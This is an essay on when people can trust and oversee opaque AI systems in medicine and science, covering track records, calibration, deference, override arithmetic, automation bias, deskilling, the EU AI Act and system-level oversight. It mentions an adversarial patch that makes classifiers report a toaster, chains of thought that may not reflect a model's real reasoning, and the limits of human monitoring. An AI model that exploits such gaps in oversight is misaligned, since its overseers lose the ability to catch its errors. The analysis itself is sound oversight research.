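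### Whether anyone can answer for the system

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that reliability is the wrong standard for science. Scientists cannot check everything their colleagues contribute, so they have to trust them. This trust is more than reliance because it can be betrayed, as when a colleague invents data. A climber who relies on a rope can be disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed. Only someone who can answer for their work can betray others, so trust is appropriate only for such agents.

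Scientists often use instruments they do not understand, and Koskinen argues that they can do so because they trust the designers. If an AI system is essentially opaque, its developers do not fully understand it either, and nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how it works. Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small printed patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. Researchers would probably notice a seagull classified as a toaster, but they might miss a less absurd mistake. Koskinen grants that computational reliabilism describes current practice well, but objects that it does not distinguish trust from reliance or address who is responsible.

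Koskinen acknowledges that human minds are opaque too. But scientists accept a colleague's claim because of a public justification that others can examine, which need not resemble the thinking that first led to the claim. An opaque system's conclusion may have no such separate justification. Koskinen therefore doesn't object to opaque systems that only suggest hypotheses, which scientists then justify by other means. The objection doesn't apply to the Jacobian counterexample, but it does apply to a prognosis whose only support is the model that produced it.

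The dispute continued in three short papers in 2024, the last of which was *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024). In the first, Peters agreed that science needs trust but argued that full understanding is too strong a condition for taking responsibility. Koskinen replied, in a passage Peters quotes, that trust requires somebody who can explain, on request, the criteria for individual classifications. In Koskinen's view, software that reconstructs afterwards how a model reached a result cannot replace that person, because it does not give researchers everything they need to evaluate the result. Developers may be morally or legally responsible for an opaque tool, but they cannot take informed responsibility for the choices made inside it.

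Peters replies that this standard would rule out trusting human scientists, who cannot be sure what influenced their own classifications. A neuroradiologist might defend a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on the scan, describing years of training and citing a record of accurate diagnoses. Peters argues that an AI system with explanation software can in principle offer all three. It can highlight the features it used, and developers can test the highlights by masking those features and seeing whether performance drops. Some uncertainty will remain, as it does throughout empirical science, so trust should come in degrees. Peters thinks that accuracy is not enough and that developers must also involve scientific experts, monitor the system and ensure its explanations are faithful enough for the purpose.

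The neuroradiologist's training and past accuracy are evidence about the neuroradiologist, whereas the plaques are evidence about the patient, because other specialists can look at them and know what they mean. An AI system might highlight a patch of lung that radiologists have no reason to find alarming. They could see where the system had found something, but not whether the patch was dangerous. Peters's comparison therefore works for conclusions that experts could have reached, but loses its most persuasive part for those they could not.

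Koskinen's demand for someone who can explain each result would exclude a good deal of successful medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. They could still be held responsible for choosing the dose, checking the evidence that it worked and watching for side effects. A hospital committee could similarly be held responsible for how it tested an AI system, which patients it allowed the system to assess and when it would stop using it, even though nobody on the committee could explain why a particular patient's cancer was likely to return.

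### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even when a doctor has good evidence that a system is reliable, it is unclear how the doctor should treat their own opinion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers systems that are *epistemic authorities*, meaning they are much better placed than the user to know the truth in some domain. According to *preemptionism*, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, the authority's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. On the *total evidence* view, the user should add the verdict to those reasons, though it may outweigh them.

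Preemptionism rests on the track-record argument. If the authority is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its verdicts, and mixing in your own opinion may make you less accurate. Grove and Meehl's arithmetic about experts who override a formula has the same structure.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask which evidence the authority has already used. Suppose a system takes a patient's weight loss into account and gives a lung shadow an 80% chance of being cancer, or odds of 4 to 1. If weight loss is twice as common in patients with cancer, a doctor who adjusts for it again counts the same evidence twice and gets odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. But suppose the patient also had pneumonia last month, and this is not in the file. If recent pneumonia is four times as common among patients whose shadows are harmless, and is independent of the other evidence,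 the doctor should lower the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. To count all the evidence correctly, the doctor should let the system's estimate replace the evidence it already used, and then add the evidence it lacked.

Lange makes three objections to preemptionism about AI. First, no authority has considered everything, and users impressed by a system's record may wrongly assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. Second, people can become stuck with a bad authority, and an AI system may give fewer warning signs, such as hesitation, than a human expert. However, a system that reports probabilities indicates uncertainty, and overseers can test whether its probabilities are accurate. Third, a doctor who gives up their own reasons for an unexplained verdict may have nothing to put in their place. The doctor would still have the system's track record as a reason to believe the verdict,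 but it would not help much if the patient developed an unexpected symptom the following week.

In Lange's own version of the total evidence view, users withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

- the claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
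- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In all other cases, the user defers. This is close to preemptionism with exceptions, so how well it works in practice depends on how well users can recognise the exceptions. Lange thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities, and that narrow medical imaging systems come closest.

The first condition can apply to systems that work well elsewhere. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology succeeded in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. The clinicians may have been wrong, but a hospital in Seoul still could not rely on the American record without testing the system on its own patients.

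### When the system has read everything

The fourth condition seems to matter less as systems take in more information. Someone who disagreed with Burgess's parole score could point to many facts that were not among its 21 factors. But if a system had processed a patient's entire file and every published paper on lung cancer, a doctor who disagreed with it could not point to any fact from those sources that the system lacked.

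Some evidence would still be missing. The patient might first mention the pneumonia in the consulting room, or look much sicker than the blood results suggest. A laboratory might have swapped two samples, leaving a false result in the file that only someone who knows the patient would question.

A system may also read a fact but fail to use it properly, as the sarcasm detectors did when they had both sources but missed what the combination showed. The doctor can check for this by deleting the fact from the file and running the system again. If the estimate hardly changes, the system may have found the same information elsewhere in the file, so the doctor should delete every mention of it and repeat the test. If the estimate still hardly changes, the system may have overlooked the fact or correctly given it little weight. To tell which, the doctor would have to know how much the fact should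 matter, which is the sort of judgement the system was needed for.

Missing facts are easier to deal with. Lange suggests that a user can give the system the missing fact and ask for an updated assessment. The doctor then only has to notice the pneumonia, and the system can combine it with the other data. This works if the system learned from enough patients with a similar history. A fact as rare as Meehl's hip cast might not change the estimate even after the doctor enters it.

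The fourth condition matters much less for a system that summarises published research, because a scientist who disagrees with the summary will mostly be relying on papers the system has read. The scientist may still have good reason to doubt the summary, since several systems in the SciConBench tests often contradicted expert reviews. But that reason falls under the second condition, recurring error, and applies to anyone who knows the test results, expert or not.

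### How long a track record has to be

Suppose an overseer wants to be 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one error in 1,000 cases. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of *n* cases in a row without an error is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.001, this falls to 5% when *n* reaches 2,995. A system that makes one error in 1,000 cases on average thus has a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors in about 3,000 cases. A shorter perfect record leaves more doubt, and if the system makes one error, it takes about 4,700 cases to reach the same 5% level.

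| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

A hospital that sees 300 suitable patients a year would need ten years to collect 3,000 cases. If the system makes ten-year prognoses, the hospital would wait another ten years for the last results. The ground truth also has to be more accurate than the system. If the biopsy report is wrong for one patient in 200, a perfect system will appear to make about 15 mistakes in 3,000 cases.

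It makes sense to demand such a low error rate for errors that have to be very rare, such as recommending a fatal dose. Nobody would demand it for difficult diagnoses, since MAI-DxO got about 17% of the journal's cases wrong and still did far better than the physicians in the published study.

Counting errors is also a poor way to test a system that reports probabilities. Its overseer can instead test its *calibration*, or whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If the system gives 400 patients a 70% chance that their cancer will spread, it should spread in about 280 of them. Chance alone could easily make that number as low as 262 or as high as 298, so even 400 cases are too few to distinguish a true rate of 70% from one of 68%.

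All these calculations treat the earlier cases as a fair sample of cases like the next one, but it is not obvious which cases those are. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that comparing a doctor with a system can give different results for the whole population, the local community or patients with a particular disease. Suppose a doctor and a system have assessed the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had a history of lung disease.

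| Patients | System correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier lung disease (900) | 837 (93%) | 765 (85%) |
| Earlier lung disease (100) | 65 (65%) | 80 (80%) |
| All (1,000) | 902 (90%) | 845 (85%) |

The system is better overall, but a patient with earlier lung disease should prefer the doctors. Computational reliabilism recommends believing whichever is more reliable, and here that depends on the group of patients. Smaller groups can match the patient more closely, but they contain fewer cases. If only 12 previous patients shared the patient's lung disease and genetic variant, the system could be right about all 12 and still have a true error rate of 22%, because a system with that error rate would get all 12 right about one time in twenty.

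Some judgements seem to be one-offs, such as a central bank's decision on whether to raise rates on a particular day, or a company's assessment of whether a new kind of AI agent is safe to release. The forecaster can still have a long record on other questions, and Metaculus uses such records to compare bots with professionals. A record is useful if the new question resembles the old ones in the ways that cause forecasting errors. It may be of little help with the AI agent, because earlier agents were less capable and the most dangerous kind of failure may never have happened.

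Even a long track record covers only past cases. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that accuracy scores depend on ground truth, and that if people had the ground truth when they had to decide, they would not need the AI system's prediction. They treat past success as one of several indicators of reliability, which also include whether the task was valid and whether performance is stable when the system changes.

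### From cases with answers to cases without them

A system's record covers only cases with known answers, which may be easier or harder than the rest. Suppose a system identifies 1,000 lung shadows as cancer. Surgeons biopsy 600 of the patients and confirm cancer in 540, or 90%. The other 400 are too frail for a biopsy, and their lungs may contain scars from old infections that look like tumours, so the system could be wrong about many of them. Its accuracy across all 1,000 cases could be anywhere from 54%, if it is wrong about all 400, to 94%, if it is right about all of them. More biopsies on fit patients would not narrow this range. Checking whether the shadows grow in a random sample of the frail patients would narrow it, though less decisively than biopsies would.

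According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), scientists are entitled to use a model's outputs as evidence if the model is accurate across the population on which they have validated it. To use its outputs beyond that population, they need a further reason to expect it to remain accurate.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that people can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works. The astronomers who published the first image of a black hole in 2019 had no earlier picture to compare it with, so they tested their software on simulated data from rings, discs and other known shapes. The physics of radio waves gave them reason to expect the real data to resemble the simulated data. Nobody knows enough about how cancers spread to simulate a patient in the same way.

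A hospital could instead give the system old records that end in 2014 and compare its predictions with what had happened by 2024. That would produce a ten-year track record within days. It would be a poor guide if treatment had changed much since 2014, or if the system had learned from the same patients' later records.

This partly answers anyone who defends premises 2 and 3 by appealing to conclusions that nobody will ever be able to check. Success on checked cases can support belief in those conclusions, but only to the extent that there is reason to think the system errs equally often when no answer is available. Opacity is a greater handicap here than within the tested range. People who know why a method works can often tell where it will stop working. With an opaque system, they may have to find out by testing, which is impossible for these conclusions.

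### After an update

A track record belongs to a particular version of a system. Developers update systems because of *dataset shift*, which Hatherley describes as a mismatch between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. This can happen when a hospital changes its record software, or when a celebrity's illness leads many more people to seek a test. Retraining on newer data can restore accuracy, but it can also change conclusions in unintended ways. In one of Hatherley's examples, a doctor enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and receives different diagnoses.

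When an updated model gives a different answer from the old version for the same input, experts cannot say why. Hatherley calls this problem *update opacity*. The newer answer is not always better. Human experts change their minds too, but a colleague can ask them why. Most software that explains a model's output describes only the current version, so it does not explain what changed.

One way to measure how much of the old version's record carries over to the new one is the *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version was right in 9,000 of 10,000 test cases and the new one is right in 9,200, with a compatibility score of 95%. The new version is better overall, but it gets 450 cases wrong that the old one got right. If most of those cases are of one kind, doctors who learned to rely on the system for such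 patients will be relying on it where it has become worse.

A hospital can test a new version on stored cases whose outcomes it already knows, rather than wait years for a new track record. The new version must not have been trained on those cases, or the test will overstate its accuracy. This is practical when updates come once a year, but a system that learns continuously from each day's patients may change before the hospital can finish testing it. Refusing all updates would keep the version with the proven record, but its accuracy could still decline as patients, scanners and treatments changed.

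## What happens when people are asked to oversee such conclusions

A good track record can justify relying on a system, but it does not show which conclusions are wrong. Hospitals commonly leave finding the errors to a doctor, who sees the system's answer and can overrule it. Whether this makes decisions more accurate depends on how well the doctor judges when to overrule the system.

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question about lung shadows correctly 90% of the time, a doctor does so 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. For 1,000 patients, the numbers are:

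| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 675 | 75 |
| Doctor wrong | 225 | 25 |

The doctor and the system disagree about 300 of the 1,000 patients, and the system is right about 225 of them. A doctor who overrules the system in every disagreement makes 750 correct decisions, and one who never overrules it makes 900. A doctor who could tell exactly when the system was wrong would make 975. The other 25 decisions would still be wrong, because the doctor and the system agree on the wrong answer and nothing prompts a second look.

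Real overseers fall in between. Each wrong answer they overrule adds one correct decision, and each right answer they overrule removes one. Since the system is right in three-quarters of the disagreements, overruling helps only if the doctor is more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. A doctor who overrules 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones gains 45 correct decisions and loses 45. If the system were right 99% of the time, the doctor would have to be more than 33 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, and even perfect choices about when to overrule would add less than one percentage point.

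An override therefore improves accuracy only when the system is more likely to be wrong than right. Lange's conditions for withholding deference amount to a list of such situations. But if one kind of error does much more harm than the other, overriding a system that is probably right can still be sensible, as when a doctor orders a biopsy of a shadow the system has judged harmless.

### People and AI systems together

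Researchers have often compared the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

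Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a set of AI agents that find new studies, extract the results and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, all on generative AI, and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI system alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two. In the 2024 analysis, these figures were 0.64 above and 0.23 below.

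The comparison with "the better of the two" is a little harsh, because nobody choosing between a doctor and a system knows beforehand which will do better. The results also varied widely, and many of the tasks, such as those in which people and AI systems created something together, had little to do with oversight. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this analysis was exploratory and does not establish a cause.

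Trials with doctors have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. Doctors diagnosed patients more accurately with an AI system than with conventional resources, whether the system gave the first opinion or the second, but they did not clearly outperform the system alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide enough detail to repeat the override arithmetic with real decisions. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with passages from guidelines and textbooks that it cited in support, and could change their own answer. The researchers' counts imply these totals:

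| Way of deciding | Correct answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 (82.6%) |
| Always accepting CORA's answer | 644 (87.5%) |
| Choosing correctly whenever only one was right | 692 (94.0%) |

CORA helped the physicians a good deal, but they would have done even better by copying its answers. In 219 cases, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both, and CORA was right in 171 of them. To match CORA's accuracy, the physicians had to be about 3.6 times as likely to reject its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In these cases they rejected 65% of its wrong answers and 36% of its right ones, so they were only 1.8 times as likely. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards, and the physicians would have had to be even more selective to match a stronger one.

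### Accepting a wrong answer

People can also overrule a machine too rarely. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should have raised doubt. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

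These radiologists knew how to read a mammogram, so they could have checked every suggestion. The ability to check a conclusion is therefore not enough for oversight, even if it is necessary, as premise 4 states. The effect may differ in size in hospitals, because the AI product was simulated and a real one should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. But rarer errors might strengthen the effect, since radiologists who had seen hundreds of correct suggestions would have even less reason to expect a wrong one.

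In the lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance made pathologists more accurate overall, and they changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 0.6% of observations. This result seems more reassuring, but the percentage includes all the cases in which the AI system was right and could hardly have misled anyone. To measure how well people catch errors, researchers have to report separately on the cases in which the system was wrong, as Chanda and colleagues did.

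In that study, physicians who were right at first kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases in which CORA was wrong. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases in which they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 in which they thought at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

These are small numbers, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have seen support because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, the result suggests that citations may not make a system easy to oversee. They are meant to let people check the answer, but the appearance of support may persuade people to accept it without checking.

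Displayed reasoning may have the same effect. Many language models generate a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps in words, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this text leads people to defer to the model in two stages. Because the text resembles a person thinking a problem through, users come to see the model as able to judge. If they also believe that it knows more than they do, they have a reason to let it judge for them. But the displayed steps may not match the process that produced the answer, and users often see only a summary. The paper concludes that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their answers.

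They ran no experiment, and they say displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. Vaccaro and colleagues found some evidence on the other side, with larger gains over people alone in experiments where the AI system explained its answers. The two findings may be compatible. If explanations make people accept more advice and most of it is right, accuracy will rise, but the remaining errors, which overseers are supposed to catch, will be harder to notice.

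### Doctors who improved on bad advice

People overseeing an AI system do not always follow its wrong advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied AI advice on treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Doctors treating sepsis have to decide how much fluid to give and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI system combined each patient's age, other illnesses, measurements, medicines and earlier treatment, found similar past patients, and ranked twelve treatment plans by predicted risk of death.

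On the records of 6,928 past patients, the system's recommendations seemed better overall than what the doctors had done, but not for some complex patients, such as those with abnormal results in several organ systems. Sivaraman and colleagues then gave six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Five sepsis experts had already scored every possible treatment for each case.

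| Way of deciding | Best treatment chosen |
|---|---|
| Always following the system's recommendation | 31.8% |
| Physicians alone | 47.1% |
| Physicians shown one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Physicians shown two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| Physicians shown options to avoid | 42.9% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They also seemed to do better than physicians working alone, although that difference could be due to chance. When the advice was poor, they often chose a plan with slightly more or less of the fluid or the drugs, and these plans were much more likely to be the best treatment than plans further from the advice. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the case. One "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

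Physicians who saw only options to avoid did significantly worse than those who saw one recommendation. The researchers had expected this less prescriptive advice to protect physicians from the system's mistakes by leaving them more room to reason for themselves.

The overseers were better than the system on these cases, so by the override arithmetic they should usually have gained by departing from its advice. The worry about conclusions beyond human capacity is about overseers like the dermatologists, who were worse than CORA and lost accuracy by departing from its advice. The sepsis experiment also could not have included a conclusion beyond every expert, because experts had decided which treatments were best.

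### Whether overseers keep their skills

Overseers may also get worse at the task while the system does it for them. In the first example, the doctor had to be three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to gain anything. If the doctor's own accuracy fell from 75% to 65%, that would rise to almost five times.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss among Polish doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Before the doctors had AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. After they began using AI regularly, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without it. HMP Global Learning Network reports an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this six-point fall.

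The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI tool arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths even without the tool.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers detected neither a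 loss nor a lasting gain.

The Norwegian figures are consistent with a small loss of skill, but hardly with one as large as the Polish estimate. But the two teams counted different kinds of growths, and the Norwegian doctors used AI for an average of only about 134 examinations each. It is still unknown whether doctors lose skill after years of using AI.

Doctors can't lose the skill of predicting from a whole file whether the lung patient's cancer will spread within a year, because no doctor has ever had it. But they still need ordinary clinical skill to notice what is missing from the file or wrong in it.

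A related problem is that scientists who rely on AI may not notice what they fail to understand. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three such illusions. Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do because a tool or a colleague seems to understand it. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. And they may believe a tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and developers.

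The second illusion is the most relevant to systems that combine many kinds of data. A team whose system has analysed every scan, genome and clinic note might believe that it has considered every possible cause of a disease. If nobody records the cause, such as a chemical in the patients' homes, the system cannot find it, and the quantity of data makes the gap harder to notice. Messeri and Crockett present these illusions as risks and do not measure how many scientists have them. Their warning that science could "produce more but understand less" is plausible, but scientists who understand less may still be able to check particular results.

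### A decision in minutes

Military intelligence may combine satellite images, intercepted messages and sensor readings, and a commander may have only minutes to act on the result. Many people would accept AI in this role if a person had to approve each action, known as having a "human in the loop". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that this is not always a meaningful safeguard, because when a model draws on thousands of data points, no person could sift through them to find out whether its output is wrong.

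Nobody could sift the data in a few minutes, but there are other ways to check a conclusion. A commander who doubts that a building is an arms depot might send a drone to look at it, or consult a source that the system did not use. Khlaaf's objection is strongest when there is no time for such checks, or when the system has already used every available source.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend human decision-making, though they concede that the person in the loop may not understand the system, may be too slow to intervene or may be prone to automation bias. They propose training people's character and practical judgement, which they think no set of rules can replace. In one of their examples, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and an operator watching the video sees no weapon.

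That example works because one source, the video, is enough to expose the mistake. If the system had flagged someone because of a pattern across phone records, travel and purchases, the operator might watch the video and see an ordinary person, but a disguised attacker would look the same. Good character would not help the operator tell the two apart.

Wood and Rebera make a better argument with another example, in which a system correctly identifies an enemy fighter but misses a reason not to attack. An officer can refuse to attack for that reason without checking the identification. This justifies having a human decide whether to attack, but it does not help the officer notice when the system has identified the wrong person. Wood and Rebera also describe judgement as a resource that can run out, and an officer who has to approve hundreds of targets in a day will have little for each.

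### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems that are used only for military purposes, but it does set rules for "high-risk" civilian ones, including some used in courts and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

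- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires the overseer to be able to tell whether a particular output is right. A doctor can interpret "70% risk of spread" correctly without knowing whether this patient's cancer will spread. The power to override is of little use without grounds for using it, but those grounds can be general. For example, the doctor may know that nobody has tested the system on patients with earlier lung disease.

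Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. This rule assumes that people can check each output, which is reasonable for faces because they can compare two pictures. The article's wording on other high-risk systems fits better with oversight of the whole system, so it does not seem to depend on premise 4. A court might still decide that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system whose individual conclusions they cannot assess.

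No court will have to decide that soon, because the requirement does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amendment that summer. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. An AI system that is part of a medical device would probably come under the later date. The requirement might never apply to it in full because, according to EEAS's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*, the EU can limit the act's application where laws on products such as medical devices already contain similar requirements.

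The act may also be poorly suited to AI agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that its approach to oversight does not fit systems meant to act largely without people. An agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result, and a stop button helps only if the person overseeing the agent knows when to press it.

### Overseeing the system instead of each answer

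If people often cannot judge single conclusions, they can try to oversee the system that produces them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and dividing the work into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the report on one patient, developers might watch for declining accuracy across thousands of patients, and a compliance officer might order retraining when patients' reports reveal a problem. Only the radiologist has to judge a single conclusion. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

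A hospital committee could oversee the lung system in four ways without having to reproduce its predictions. It could check the incoming data for swapped samples, missing scans and copied notes. It could restrict the system to the kinds of patients it has been tested on. It could compare predictions with later outcomes, and it could keep the power to withdraw the system or postpone an operation.

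Comparing predictions with outcomes can be slow. Suppose the system normally makes wrong predictions for 10% of patients, but a new scanner raises the error rate to 15%. The committee reviews 300 patients at a time and investigates if it finds 40 or more errors. It would detect the increase about 80% of the time. If the error rate were still 10%, it would investigate needlessly about 4% of the time. But a hospital with 300 suitable patients a year would take a year to collect them and another to learn whose cancer had spread. In the meantime, about 15 additional patients a year would receive a wrong prediction. Withdrawing the system would protect later patients but would not reverse operations already performed.

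Software developers have a similar problem because AI agents can write code faster than people can read it. In a simple model from *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026), reviewers can read 100 changes a week and catch 80% of the faulty ones they read. If agents make 1,000 changes a week, the reviewers catch only 8% of all faulty changes. Gholinejad proposes that people review the project's main decisions and the agreements between its parts, while software checks every change against them. This should help with changes that break a recorded rule, but not when the rule is out of date.

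Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote an OpenAI researcher who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and propose audits to test whether people understand the work they oversee. Independent auditors would select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without help from AI.

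The people must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done, and understand the main findings reasonably well. They do not have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that fully. If they fail, they must stop developing that work and postpone any release that depends on it until they have fixed the failure. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

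A hospital could audit its committee in the same way, without expecting it to explain individual predictions. The audit would expose a committee that had merely approved what the developer told it, but not a mistake that a well-informed committee would also make.

Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, people comment less per line of code as output grows. This supports their account of the problem, but they have not tried the audits they propose on a development team. They also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Gaube and colleagues have applied their framework to several fields on paper, and Gholinejad reports no measured effect.

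Researchers have tested a narrower design in which the system gives no advice when it is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians chose the right treatment for acute respiratory failure 62% of the time on their own, 50% with an inaccurate AI system, and 55% when the system withheld its doubtful answers. But withholding answers also led clinicians to miss more patients who needed treatment, perhaps because they took the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong. Debate or a second AI system might also help an overseer decide which conclusions to doubt, within the limits described earlier.

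The Swedish breast-screening trial compared people and AI working together with standard practice, and researchers judged the combination by how many cancers it found or missed. Hospitals could test oversight of the lung system this way. Some, chosen at random, would let doctors overrule any prediction, while the others would let them do so only when a fact was missing from the file or the patient was outside the tested group. Comparing how patients fared under the two rules would show which worked better, even if doctors couldn't check individual predictions in time.
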